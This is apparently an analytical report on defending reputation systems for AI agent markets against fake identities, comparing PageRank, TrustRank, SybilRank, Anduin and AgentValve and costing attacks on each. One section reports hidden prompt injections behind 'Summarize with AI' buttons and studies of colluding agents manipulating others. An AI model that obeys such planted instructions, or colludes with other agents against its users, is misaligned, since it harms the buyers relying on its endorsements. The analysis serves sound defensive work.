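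Averaging two scores can also remove protection that both had. Value protection survives, because an agent that can't raise its value under either score can't raise the average, but rank protection may be lost. In Tang's counterexample, one score always gives agent 1 zero points and agent 2 one point. The other always gives agent 1 1.5 points, and gives agent 2 one point only if agent 1 endorses it. Neither ranking can be manipulated on its own. Their average puts agent 2 ahead, 1 to 0.75, but if agent 1 withdraws its endorsement, agent 2 drops to 0.5 and falls behind. The same risk arises whenever a registry adds up several separate measures of reputation.

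### A good score can be lent to many fakes

The definitions of value and rank protection compare each of the attacker's identities with the attacker's original position. They do not limit how many identities the attacker can place at or below that position. Suppose that one of A's contacts endorses an attacker, who then endorses a thousand fakes. Under the shortest-path rule, the attacker scores ½ and each fake scores ⅓. An honest agent four links away scores ¼, so all thousand fakes rank ahead of it. This does not violate rank protection, because the attacker already ranked ahead of that agent, but A's list of possible partners is now full of fakes.

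An attacker can gain even more from fakes under maximum flow. The score calculates the flow to each agent separately, so if the attacker gives its fakes large enough links, each gets the attacker's full score. If customers chose partners at random in proportion to their scores, as peers did in the EigenTrust simulations, a hundred such fakes would multiply the attacker's weight in the draw by 101.

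For this reason, *MeritRank* defines a successful attack more broadly. It argues that personalised PageRank, hitting time and maximum flow are all vulnerable, because every fake identity along a path can have a positive reputation. Its scheme is designed to limit the gain from an attack rather than eliminate it.

Lending becomes more damaging if reputation can be spent. In some networks, participants earn credit by working for others and use it up by requesting work. Suppose an attacker does ten hours of honest work for Alice, then reports that a fake identity has done ten hours of work for the attacker. If trust is transitive, Alice extends some credit to the fake. The fake takes work from her until the credit runs out, and the attacker then replaces that fake with another. The debts belong to the discarded fakes, so they don't appear on the attacker's own record.

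In 2011, Sven Seuken and David Parkes proved that some highly profitable attacks of this type are unavoidable in any such system that meets three requirements. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) re-examined that proof and found that the result does not hold under a more rigorous definition of benefiting from an attack. It also identified properties that leave a system open to such attacks and proposed a minimal set of requirements for resisting them, which it describes as stronger than the results of Cheng and Friedman. A network that lets agents spend their reputation therefore cannot rely on value protection alone.

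In Resnick and Sami's model, each party keeps a trust balance for every other party and deals directly with those whose balance covers the possible loss. Chains of trust allow more deals but also give attackers more ways to exploit the community. Resnick and Sami proved that any protocol for indirect trust involves some friction.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, a later paper, gives a protocol that provably limits damage without using scores. It is designed for users who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The worst-case loss per user grows more slowly than the average number of interactions per user and does not depend on the number of users. This guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if different groups have incompatible tastes. However, the limit applies to the damage each malicious user can do, so an attacker with more identities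 may still do more damage in total.

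## How much protection do trusted starting points give?

Cheng and Friedman's theorem covers only scores that treat all participants alike, so it does not apply when the random walk restarts only at trusted seeds, as in EigenTrust. The seeds may be the same for everyone, or each user may start the walk from itself, which gives each user a separate ranking.

### Why unconnected fakes score zero

Suppose an attacker controls a group that contains no seed and has no attack edge. Only seeds receive a share of the restart, so neither the restart nor outsiders add anything to the group's total score, T. Its only score is what its members pass to one another, so T is at most d × T. Since d is below 1, T must be zero, however many members the group has.

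The proof assumes that participants without outgoing links don't pass score to the fakes by default. If the system treats these participants as linking to everyone, each honest one gives every fake a little score. Returning that score to the seeds instead prevents this.

The choice of restart therefore matters more than the rest of the PageRank formula. *The Trust Fabric* (2025), a proposal for networks of AI agents, describes its variant of PageRank as more robust to fake identities, but allows the restart to be either uniform or specific to the application. Only an application-specific restart can provide that robustness. With a uniform restart, a hundred fake identities still lift an unknown agent to about 46 times the average score.

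The proof also holds when a user starts the walk from itself. No authority then has to choose the seeds. But a new user has not dealt with anyone yet, so it gives everyone else a score of zero. It has to use someone else's seeds until it has some experience of its own.

### What one honest link is worth

An attacker with an attack edge does get some score. Let λ again be the inflow from outsiders' links, now counted for the whole group. The group's total then satisfies

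T ≤ λ + d × T, so T ≤ λ/(1 − d).

At d = 0.85 the limit is 6.67λ, and the group reaches it if none of its members links to an outsider. If the system forbids self-links, a single target can hold up to λ/(1 − d²), or about 3.6λ, as in the farm calculation. Neither limit depends on the number of fakes.

Suppose an honest agent has a score of 0.01 and ten outgoing links, one of which goes to the attacker. The inflow is 0.85 × 0.01/10, or 0.00085. However many members the attacker's group has, its total score can be at most 0.0057, and its target's score at most 0.0031.

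The attacker still does better than honest agents in the same position. An honest agent that receives another of those ten links, and gets nothing back from the agents it endorses, scores 0.00085. If it endorses ten agents, it passes 0.00007 to each. The attacker's target scores more than 40 times that amount, because it is one link closer to the seeds and keeps its score circulating.

Once the restart is limited to seeds, registering more fakes doesn't raise the attacker's total reputation. To raise it, the attacker needs more or better attack edges, so the protection depends on how carefully honest participants make links.

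### A test on 31 million websites

On the web, people who make good pages have little reason to link to spam. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, called this "approximate isolation" and used it to separate reputable sites from spam. They knew of exceptions, since spammers post links on unmoderated message boards, and some build a "honey pot", a site with useful material that attracts honest links and contains hidden links to spam.

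TrustRank is PageRank with d = 0.85 and a restart limited to seed sites that a person has checked. To find candidates, the researchers ran PageRank with every link reversed, which favours sites whose links lead to many others. Many of the top-ranked sites were spam, partly because spammers had copied an entire web directory, including its links. The researchers took the first 25,000 sites, removed those missing from the major directories, and inspected 1,250 of the remaining 7,900. They kept 178 as seeds, each run by an identifiable institution or company.

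The test used all the pages that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003, grouped into 31 million sites. The researchers sorted the sites by PageRank into 20 groups with equal total scores and drew 50 sites from each. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. The researchers then ranked all the sites by TrustRank and divided them into 20 groups of the same sizes as the PageRank groups.

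Spam made up almost 20 per cent of the usable sample in the second-highest PageRank group, and half in the ninth and tenth. The five highest TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam. TrustRank separated spam from good sites less well further down, and its eleventh group was 31 per cent spam. One of the researchers judged all the sites, which they acknowledge could have biased the results.

The method also makes two kinds of error, which the same paper shows in an example network of seven pages. A bad page with one careless link from a good page scored 0.13, higher than a good page that scored 0.12. Another good page scored zero because no page linked to it.

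### Limits on the number of fakes

Other defences limit how many fakes an honest user accepts, rather than how much score the fakes hold. They use social networks in which each link is a relationship both people have agreed to. An attacker can create any number of fakes, but each link between a fake and an honest user, called an attack edge, needs the honest user's agreement.

In *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006), each participant sends a random route through the network. An honest user accepts a stranger only if their routes meet and the stranger has registered at the meeting point. Two routes that cross the same link in the same direction stay together from then on, so all the fakes' routes through one attack edge merge. Each route has room for only one registration at a given participant, which leaves few places for fakes to register.

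*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, improved the method by using many short routes. The table gives their approximate figures for an artificial network with a million honest users.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted per attack edge | 2,000 | 10 |
| Growth of that limit with n honest users | √n × log n | log n |
| Attack edges beyond which the limit fails | 15,000 | 100,000 |
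| Attack edges needed for fakes to outnumber honest users | 500 | 100,000 |

SybilLimit proves that any defence of this type must accept at least a constant number of fakes per attack edge, so its own protocol is within a factor of log n of the best possible.

Both guarantees assume that the honest part of the network is "fast mixing", meaning that after roughly log n steps, a random walk's position barely depends on where it started. This isn't true of a network made up of separate clusters. Yu and colleagues tested three real networks and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough. The guarantees also assume that links represent much stronger trust than a record of past transactions does. Most proposed links between AI agents are such records, so the figure of ten fakes per attack edge may not apply to them.

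### Fakes or just strangers?

If honest users do form clusters, a defence can mistake distant honest users for fakes. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared four defences, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit, and found that all of them ranked users by how well they were connected to a trusted user. In a network of two communities with 256 members each, the four rankings agreed closely in placing the trusted user's own community first, but agreed on little else. An ordinary algorithm for finding communities, which wasn't designed to detect fakes, detected them about as well as the four defences did.

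The researchers then varied how clustered the honest users were while keeping the number of users and links the same. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen honest user ranks above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. As the honest users split into two communities, the accuracy of all four defences fell close to 0.5. Across eight real networks, the correlation between clustering and accuracy was −0.81.

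Attackers can weaken these defences further by choosing where to connect. In a network of 514 graduate students on Facebook, Viswanath and colleagues let the fakes place their links near the trusted user. With the number of attack edges unchanged, accuracy fell below 0.5, which means the defences tended to rank fakes above honest users.

The 6.67λ limit still holds in such a network because it doesn't assume fast mixing. But λ depends on the endorser's score, and a link from an agent near the seeds passes on more score. The limit also doesn't cover honest agents in a distant cluster, which may score lower than the attacker.

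One remedy that Viswanath and colleagues suggested was to give the defence known honest users, or seeds, in every community. SybilRank does this. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues described it in 2012 in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*. All trust starts on the seeds, and in each round every user divides their trust equally among their friends. The process stops after about log n rounds, before much trust has crossed the attack edges, and each user's trust is then divided by their number of friends. SybilRank doesn't return any trust to the seeds between rounds, because that would favour fakes near the seeds.

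Stopping the trust calculation early is essential. In an example with five honest users and four fakes, the honest users hold 85 per cent of all trust after four rounds. If the calculation runs until it settles, each user's trust is proportional to their number of friends, and the honest users' share falls to 54 per cent.

### The trial at Tuenti

Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users and 1.4 billion links. Tuenti employed 14 people full-time to check accounts that users had reported, and only about 5 per cent of those accounts were fake. To choose seeds, the researchers found the network's communities with an algorithm and checked a few users in each by hand.

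All 2,000 users inspected at the very bottom of the ranking were fake. Samples suggested that about 90 per cent of the lowest 200,000 were fake. Checking these accounts would take about 570 hours, compared with 10,300 hours to find as many fakes through user reports.

Above the lowest 200,000 users, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50 per cent and then to 10 per cent. Cao and colleagues attribute this to fakes that had made friends with many real users. Confidentiality prevented them from publishing an estimate of how many fakes the method missed. The trial therefore shows that a very low score was a good warning sign, but not that a high score was a reason to trust a user, which is what someone choosing a business partner needs to know.

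Tuenti also suited the method because users could join only by invitation and the fakes often linked to one another. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) studied Renren, a Chinese network that anyone could join. According to Cao and colleagues, 70 per cent of the fakes detected there had no links to other fakes. Such fakes don't form a separate region that a defence could cut off.

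Later work assumed that fakes can easily befriend real users. Boshmaf (2016) describes Íntegro, which predicts which real users are likely to accept fakes as friends and gives their links less weight. At Tuenti it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank. A tenfold improvement is possible only where SybilRank's own precision was 10 per cent or less, so its 90 per cent precision did not hold everywhere. *Friend or Faux* (2020), a study of Facebook, found that people respond differently to friend requests from fakes and from real users, so fakes can be detected after sending only a few requests. A market could use refused offers between agents in the same way, if it recorded them.

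### How easily can an AI agent be won over?

An attacker needs an honest agent to link to it, and the simplest way to get that link is to do a small job well. If delegated tasks or payments count as links, each satisfied customer adds an attack edge, and the attacker may even earn money from the work. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that copying an AI agent's abilities costs almost nothing, and that tests for unique human beings don't work on agents. It treats this as a problem of counting identities, but in a system with trusted seeds, copying also helps an attacker collect links, because a thousand copies of one competent agent can serve a thousand customers at the same time.

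Text can also influence an agent directly. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies had hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button sends the user's AI assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. It has since added protections to its own assistant, Copilot, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026). The counts don't show how often the attempts worked. If one does work on an agent that also chooses suppliers, the resulting link comes from an honest party and looks like any other.

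Agents can also persuade one another. In *Colosseum* (2026), colluding agents presented poor choices as helpful advice, claimed authority, or offered favours. In every setting but one, at least one of these tactics brought the colluders closer to the result they wanted, though some tactics backfired badly in other settings. The experiment measured the colluders' success at shared tasks, so it gives only indirect evidence about endorsements. Agents can also influence one another through payment, and the effects might last. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tests whether agents rewarded for accepting a partner's unchecked reports keep accepting them after the rewards stop.

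None of this breaks the 6.67λ limit, but it may increase λ. Let q be the share of honest agents' endorsements, weighted by their scores, that goes to attackers. If the attackers control no seeds and link only to one another, their share of all standing is

dq/(1 − d + dq).

| Honest endorsements that go to attackers (q) | Attackers' share of standing, d = 0.85 | Attackers' share of standing, d = 0.5 |
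|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 5% | 22% | 5% |
| 10% | 36% | 9% |
| 20% | 53% | 17% |

At the usual damping factor, attackers who win a tenth of honest agents' endorsements hold more than a third of all reputation. If many agents run on the same model, a text that misleads one into endorsing an attacker may also mislead the others, whereas a human attacker on Tuenti had to befriend people one at a time.

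Lowering d helps much more against a link farm when restarts go only to trusted seeds than when restarts are spread evenly over all agents. But the seeds always keep at least 1 − d of all standing. At d = 0.5 they keep at least half, so the ranking mostly reflects the opinion of whoever chose them.

### Who chooses the seeds?

According to *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), the human choice of seeds determines what counts as trust in TrustRank. The people choosing seeds can judge only sites they understand. When Gyöngyi and colleagues evaluated their sample of 1,000 sites, they could not classify 43, mostly East Asian sites with no English translation. A market for agents would need seeds in every language and trade it serves, or good agents in the languages and trades without seeds would score close to zero.

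Outside data can replace human judges in choosing the trusted starting points, or seeds, as Shi and Joo propose for TraceRank. But an attacker who can fake one of the signals in that data can create a seed.

Taking over a seed gives an attacker far more standing than an ordinary attack edge does. If the attacker controls one of K equal seeds, its group receives (1 − d)/K from the restart in every round. By the same calculation as before, a group that links to no outsiders then holds 1/K of all standing, even if no honest agent has ever endorsed it. That share would be 0.6 per cent with TrustRank's 178 seeds and a third with three seeds. Adding seeds reduces the damage one bad seed can do, but somebody has to check every seed and keep checking it.

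A system can avoid some of the work of choosing seeds by picking new ones from the top of its own ranking, but attackers who reach the top can then become seeds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar danger, in which colluding agents shape the reputation records that newer agents rely on.

TrustGraph, a small network of human experts, shows how much power seeds can have. *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (Hartnell and Battaglia, 2024) describes how it began in November 2024 with three named people as seeds and grew to 65 members. Members vouch for one another, and a PageRank-style calculation turns these vouches into scores, which ranged from 34 to 1,811 with a median of 76. The scores affect who evaluates grant applications and how much members earn. Experts without connections can send their credentials to the seeds' operators for review, and 12 joined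 this way.

Hartnell and Battaglia conclude that the network grew without centralisation and resists fake identities. By their own account, though, the pilot was only days old, which is too short a time to show that the network resists attack. The review process is a sensible way to handle newcomers, but it makes the seeds' operators the gatekeepers for anyone who doesn't already know a member.

### Honest newcomers

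Trusted seeds protect a network by giving a score of zero to any agent they don't link to, directly or through others, and this includes honest newcomers. In the TrustRank data, 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links and therefore scored zero, whether they were good or bad. That did little harm in web search, where such sites already ranked low. It matters more to a new agent that needs its first customer, because even a fake agent with a tiny share of an attacker's score ranks above it.

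Agents with a few links may fare little better if they are far from the seeds. Cao and colleagues ran EigenTrust with five seeds on an artificial network of 10,000 honest users and 5,000 fakes. A few users near the seeds received most of the trust. More than 9,400 of the honest users had less than twice the average trust per link, and their scores did not separate them from the fakes. SybilRank spreads trust more evenly, but at Tuenti the researchers left out very recent users because real newcomers had too few friends to be told apart from fakes.

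A designer could help newcomers by dividing part of the restart, say a tenth, equally among all identities and reserving the rest for seeds. Every honest newcomer would then have a small score and could pass some of it on. But the farm of 101 identities in a market of 1,100 would hold 0.9 per cent of all standing without any attack edges, instead of zero. Its owner could push that share towards 10 per cent by registering more fakes, but could not exceed 10 per cent without attack edges.

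## Does it help to cap how much trust can flow?

With trusted seeds, an attacker's score depends on the endorsements it gets from honest agents, but PageRank sets no fixed limit on how much score one endorsement can pass on. If a high-scoring agent endorses only one supplier, it passes on 85 per cent of its score, even if it has never risked more than a cent on that supplier. Flow-based methods give each link a capacity, such as the amount of money that one agent has already paid another.

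### A cut in a small network

In an example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, A and C are honest agents, and B belongs to an attacker who also runs four fakes. The links have these capacities:

- A to B: 10
- A to C: 15
- C to B: 10
- B to each fake: 1,000

Ten units can flow from A to B directly and another 10 through C, so the maximum flow from A to B is 20. The link from A to C can carry 15, but only 10 of those can continue to B. The maximum flow from A to any one of the fakes is also 20, although B's links to them can carry far more.

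A cut is a set of links whose removal separates two points. Removing the links from A to B and from C to B separates A from B and all the fakes. Anything that flows from A to a fake must cross one of those two links, so the flow cannot exceed their combined capacity of 20. Removing both of A's links would have the same effect, but their combined capacity is 25, so that cut sets a looser limit. By a standard theorem, the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. The attacker cannot raise the limit by registering ten thousand more fakes with enormous links to one another, because this doesn't change the links from A and C to B.

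A separate calculation for each identity would still give B and every fake 20. If a system calculates the flow to all of them at once, they share a total of 20.

*Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (Levien and Aiken, 1998) proposes a flow-based test for deciding which cryptographic keys to trust, and shows that it reaches the theoretical best case. But *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (Levien, 2004) argues that even the best case is poor if a test judges each identity separately. Suppose the test accepts a member who has only three endorsers. An attacker who takes over those three accounts can make them endorse any number of fakes. Each fake then has the same three endorsers as the accepted member, so the test has to accept them all.

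### Advogato, SumUp and Bazaar

Levien's website, Advogato, calculated the flow to everyone at once. It opened in November 1999 as a message board for free software developers, who certified one another. Members closer to a fixed set of seeds had more capacity, and accepting a member used up one unit. A member with a capacity of 9 could pass on 8, so if that member certified an attacker by mistake, at most eight fake accounts could get in through that certification. After about 18 months the site had more than 1,000 active members and very little spam, which Levien offers as anecdotal evidence that the method worked. But Ruderman, in *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, found a gap in the security proof. The limit depends on members' capacities after the attack, and an attacker can raise them. An attacker who deceives one member near the seeds and many distant ones can have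 the first certify the others, which moves them closer to the seeds and increases their capacity. Ruderman concludes that the attacker's gain can grow with the square of the effort, and that PageRank does not have this problem.

SumUp, which Tran, Min and colleagues describe in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, counts votes on online content by treating each vote as one unit of flow between the voter and a trusted vote collector. If every link could carry only one vote, a collector with four links could receive only four votes, so SumUp gives extra capacity to links near the collector and a capacity of 1 to all the others. An attack edge far from the collector can then pass only one false vote, however many fake accounts the attacker creates. In tests on real social networks, SumUp collected more than 90 per cent of honest votes when fewer than 1 per cent of honest users voted. But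 when one of the collector's own four links led to the attacker, 800 false votes got through against 400 honest voters. After the collector reported false votes once, the number fell to 97. Because the limit applies to each link rather than each person, a user with three links can still gain by voting under three names.

*Bazaar*, by Post, Shah and Mislove, applies maximum flow to online sales. It describes an eBay user who opened 260 accounts, invented positive feedback and stole more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people. In the Bazaar system, a link's capacity is the total value of the successful sales between two users. Before each new sale, the marketplace calculates the maximum flow between buyer and seller, and flags the sale if the price exceeds it. If the sale goes ahead, Bazaar puts capacity equal to the price on hold until the buyer gives feedback. A seller with a good record therefore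 cannot take hundreds of orders at once and disappear before the first complaint. In a simulation on 90 days of sales in five popular categories of eBay's British site, with over 3 million users, Bazaar would have flagged more than £164,000 worth of auctions that later received negative feedback, while rarely affecting honest users.

### Rating services by who else paid them

Bazaar relies on a marketplace operator and on buyers who leave feedback, while Anduin, the rating system by Ramji and colleagues, needs only a public record of payments. Their data come from x402, a payment protocol for machines, and contain 66 million payments from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments total $6.1 million, or about nine cents each. The next-largest protocol of this kind had handled about $270,000.

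Anduin arranges these payments in a network with buyers on one side and providers on the other. The capacity of a link is the amount the buyer has paid the provider in the past 90 days. Anduin rates a provider that a buyer has never used by following routes from the buyer to a provider the buyer has paid, then to another customer of that provider, and then to the new provider.

In Ramji and colleagues' example, a buyer has paid $4 to a provider P and wants a rating for Q. Two other customers have used both. One paid $8 to each, and the other paid $1 to each. The three versions of the rating treat the buyer's $4 differently.

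| Rating | Treatment of the buyer's $4 | Rating of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | Both customers share it, as in an ordinary maximum flow | 4 |
| Sum | Each customer gets a separate copy: the first uses all 4 and the second uses 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Amplified | The customers pool their copies, so there is 8 to share, and the first customer alone can use all of it | 8 |

A provider's flow rating cannot exceed the buyer's total spending, so many providers can tie at that limit. The other two versions relax the limit so that further customers can still raise a provider's rating.

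All three guarantee that if an attacker has spent m dollars at providers it does not own, its own provider's rating cannot exceed m, however many fake customers it creates. Trust can reach the attacker's provider only through its customers. If all those customers are fakes, the most that can flow into them is what they have paid the buyer's existing providers. Those payments cost the attacker real money and form a cut that limits the total flow. Payments from the fakes to the attacker's own provider come after the cut, so they cannot raise the limit.

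A one-cent payment could lift a service close to the top under TraceRank, but here it is therefore worth only one cent. However, the theorem limits a service's rating, not its rank. If the leading competitor has a rating of two cents, the attacker needs only a little more than two cents to beat it.

### What does first place cost?

Ramji and colleagues estimated the price of a high rank using the network as it stood on 21 June 2026. They selected the 813 buyers who, within the next 30 days, paid an established provider for the first time. Each rating method ranked the possible new providers for each buyer, 381 on average. A method's first guess counted as correct if its top provider was the one the buyer chose next. The researchers then calculated the least an attacker would have to pay to put its own provider in a given place in the rankings for all 813 buyers, with a fee of 1.7 cents per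 transaction.

| Ranking method | First guess correct | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-10 place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 | $310 |
| Money received from customers who share a provider with the buyer | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of such customers (collaborative filtering) | 23.2% | $358 | $100 | $50 |
| Anduin, flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 | $898 |
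| Anduin, sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 | $554 |

Collaborative filtering, the standard method behind "customers who bought this also bought" recommendations, predicts purchases about as well as the amplified rating. But it counts a fake customer as much as a real one, and creating a fake customer takes only two tiny payments. Capturing first place for all 813 buyers costs 23 times as much under the amplified rating as under collaborative filtering.

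The strict flow rating, which doesn't relax the limits, produced a tie between several providers for 78 per cent of buyers and ranked the right one first less than 5 per cent of the time.

Ramji and colleagues define the simple count as a count of different buyers, but the high price they give for first place corresponds to 12.8 million transaction fees. Their 90-day data contain only 136,646 buyers, so the calculation must have counted payments instead. In a true count of buyers, an attacker could beat any provider for at most about $2,300.

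An attacker may only need to reach the top 25 if agents consider that many providers and choose among them by price. Getting onto that list for every buyer costs $554 under the amplified rating, or 68 cents per buyer. Collaborative filtering is still cheaper to manipulate, but the amplified rating costs 11 times as much to manipulate, down from 23 times for first place.

### Where Anduin's guarantee stops

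The proof assumes that the attacker's provider has never served an honest customer. In the example with P and Q, if Q belongs to the attacker and the other two customers are honest, Q gets an amplified rating of 8 just by selling something, without the attacker paying anyone.

Dissatisfied customers also raise Q's rating, because x402 buyers pay in advance and Anduin counts every payment. A victim who paid $8 for useless work raises it more than a happy customer who paid $1. Repeat purchases often cannot correct this, because 51 per cent of the buyer-provider pairs in the data have only one payment. Ramji and colleagues also tested a version that counts the number of different days on which a buyer paid a provider. Its first guesses were the most accurate, at 25.5 per cent, and it makes an attacker wait as well as pay. They left it out of the cost comparison because they could not put a price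 on waiting.

A second assumption is that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer has already paid. Suppose the buyer has paid $4 to P, which the attacker secretly owns. The attacker can set up 100 fake customers, each of which pays $4 to P and $4 to Q, which the attacker also owns. All the money returns to the attacker except $3.40 in fees on the 200 payments. Q's sum and amplified ratings both rise to 400, but its flow rating stays at 4 because the buyer's own payment still limits it. The versions that predict purchases well are therefore the ones the attacker can inflate if the buyer has made a single purchase from a provider the attacker owns.

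Even when both assumptions hold, the protection is weaker for large buyers, which are cheap to capture relative to what they spend. The biggest spender among the 813 had paid out $12,612 in 90 days, and first place in its ranking cost about $291, or 2.3 per cent of that. If the buyer spent the same amount over the next 90 days, an attacker would profit by diverting one dollar in forty. Capturing the top 79 buyers, which made 91 per cent of the group's spending, cost 14.6 per cent of what they spent. Capturing the other 734 cost a further $2,769, almost three-quarters of their combined spending.

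The attack costs also include the full amount of every payment to an outside provider, but an attacker that can use or resell the services it buys will recover part of the cost.

The accuracy test is limited because it measures whether a ranking predicts the next purchase and doesn't check if the chosen provider did good work. The sample is also unusual, since only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day window paid anyone again in the following month, and the 813 are a subset of those.

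A buyer that has made no payments gets no ratings, so Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list of providers. One payment is then enough to open some routes, but the buyer's first provider also determines which other customers the buyer learns from. If an attacker wins that first sale, the second assumption fails for that buyer from the start. New providers remain unrated until a customer who shares a provider with the buyer tries them.

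### Limiting the loss instead

Anduin helps a buyer choose a provider but not decide how much to risk. AgentValve, the protocol by Zhang and colleagues, limits the payments themselves. It adapts Bazaar's approach to markets without an operator. A smart contract on a blockchain stores the trust network and allows a payment only if the available capacity between buyer and seller covers the price. The buyer can get a suitable route from any program that can search the public network, and the contract checks it.

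When a payment goes through, the contract reserves an equal amount of capacity on every link along the route. If E pays C $5 through B, five units on each of the links from E to B and from B to C become unavailable to other payments. E's feedback then determines what happens to the reserved capacity.

| E's feedback | Reserved capacity | E's direct link to C |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Becomes available again | Grows by 5 |
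| Neutral, or none before the deadline | Becomes available again | No change |
| Negative | Disappears permanently | No change |

An agent therefore loses trust when it makes a bad introduction. If B introduces C to E and C cheats E, B's link to C and E's link to B both shrink. PageRank has no such rule, so an agent that endorses a cheat keeps its own score.

Reserving capacity also makes the fakes share a single limit. In the network with A, B and C, rating each fake separately gives each one 20. AgentValve would let A pay $20 to one fake, but then no honest agent could pay anything to B or the other fakes until that payment was settled. Zhang and colleagues prove that honest agents can never lose more in total to attackers at any one time than the capacity of the links from honest agents to attackers.

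To test this, the researchers marked five regions of a network as hostile and added up to 10,000 fake identities to each. The possible loss stayed at the original limit. Under two simpler policies, which based payments on the number or value of positive reviews, it grew to 10,000 times that limit. The comparison adds little to the proof, because the researchers had set both policies to give each identity the full limit, but it does show that their program follows the design.

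The proof limits the possible loss at any one moment, but not the total over time. If buyers fail to notice bad work before the deadline, the contract treats their silence as neutral and restores the capacity. An attacker with a $20 limit can then steal another $20 in each later period. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to complain but ties up honest capacity for longer. Attackers can also raise their limit by doing good work. Each satisfied customer adds the price of the job to its direct link to the provider, so after $500 of honest work a provider may be able to steal $500 more.

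### Draining honest capacity

If negative feedback destroys capacity, an attacker can pose as a buyer, send payments through honest agents, and complain about every payment until honest agents can no longer trade with one another.

AgentValve makes this attack cost money. To send a payment through an honest agent, the attacker needs its own link to that agent. It can get one only by paying an honest agent and leaving positive feedback. AgentValve also limits the number of links in a route.

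Suppose a route can have at most six links. The attacker buys $10 of work from an honest agent and praises it, which creates a link with a capacity of $10. It then pays $10 to its own second account through that agent and four other honest agents. This works only if the last of them trusts the second account with $10. The attacker then complains, and the four links between the five honest agents each lose $10 of capacity. Because the second payment went to the attacker itself, a real purchase of only $10 has destroyed $40 of capacity between honest agents.

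Zhang and colleagues prove that the capacity destroyed never exceeds H − 1 times what the attacker has paid to honest agents, where H is the maximum number of links in a route. In a purpose-built artificial network, the measured ratio reached 15 for H = 16. In their closing discussion, they count the attacker's payments more fully and lower the limit to H − 2 for routes of three links or more, which agrees with the example above. On a network derived from real payments, the average ratio peaked at 3.6. But the limit is based on the attacker's gross payments, so the real cost is lower than the theorem suggests for an attacker that obtains refunds or buys services it needed anyway.

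Losing a little capacity can also do a lot of damage if the loss falls on central links. In the network of real payments, removing the most central link broke 12 per cent of all connections between pairs of participants. Targeted removal of 50 of the 1,628 links broke half of the connections, while removing 50 at random broke only 6 per cent. Denser artificial networks held up much better.

An attacker can also block trade without complaining, by repeatedly making a payment and leaving the capacity reserved until the deadline. Zhang and colleagues discuss shorter routes and other possible remedies, but leave this problem for future work.

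### What honest agents pay for the limit

A cap also stops honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built their network of real payments from Ethereum transfers between owners of agents in the ERC-8004 registry. It has 1,055 owners, and a route exists for only 1.8 per cent of possible pairs of payer and payee. They assumed that every past payer had been satisfied, so the true network of trust may have even fewer links.

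In a test of 100 payments between owners connected by a route, each for at most the median link capacity of about $12, AgentValve let half through when it could use up to eight routes per payment and ten links per route. For 44 of the 100, the network did not have enough capacity by any route. With a single route of at most two links, only 13 succeeded. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, the more generous setting let all payments through. The approach may therefore suit a mature market better than the present one, although real markets rarely spread their links as evenly as this.

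Payments to popular providers can also fail because they compete for the same few routes. In a simulation of 1,600 such payments, only 37 per cent went through, even after buyers looked for new routes and tried again.

Payments through the contract also cost more than ordinary transfers. At the Ethereum prices that Zhang and colleagues assume, a payment over a direct link costs 4 to 21 cents, roughly three times as much as an ordinary transfer. A payment using eight links costs 11 to 56 cents, and leaving positive feedback costs another 1 to 7 cents. In the Ethereum data, 87 per cent of payments were between owners who had dealt before, so most would qualify for a direct link. But the median x402 payment is one cent, so on Ethereum AgentValve makes sense for larger purchases. Anduin adds no charge to the payment because it only reads the existing record.

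### Who guarantees the first payment?

AgentValve starts from seeds called TrustRoots, which receive fixed-capacity links to chosen providers at setup. All later trust comes from these links, so who chooses the seeds matters as much here as in EigenTrust.

The roots give newcomers a way to join the network, which a score restarted only at seeds does not. A new provider can pay a non-refundable fee and receive a link from a root with a capacity equal to the fee. If it pays $5, customers can risk up to $5 on it. If the provider cheats them of $5 and they complain, it has gained nothing, and registering a hundred fakes would cost a hundred fees. A new buyer with no links of its own can make its first payment through a root.

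These rules work only if the roots are honest, which the proof assumes. A new buyer's payment passes through a root even though the buyer has never extended trust to it. If an attacker controlled both the root and the provider, the payment would cross no link from an honest agent, so only the capacity that the root had given the provider would limit the loss, and the cut would not. The fee also protects buyers only if they notice the fraud in time. A provider whose customers stay silent can recover its $5 in the first period and profit from the second onward.

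The size of the fee also creates a conflict. A provider of expensive work must either pay a large sum in advance or build up its capacity through many small jobs. Honest newcomers face the same burden as fraudulent ones, and a rich attacker may bear it more easily.

### Whom to trust, and with how much

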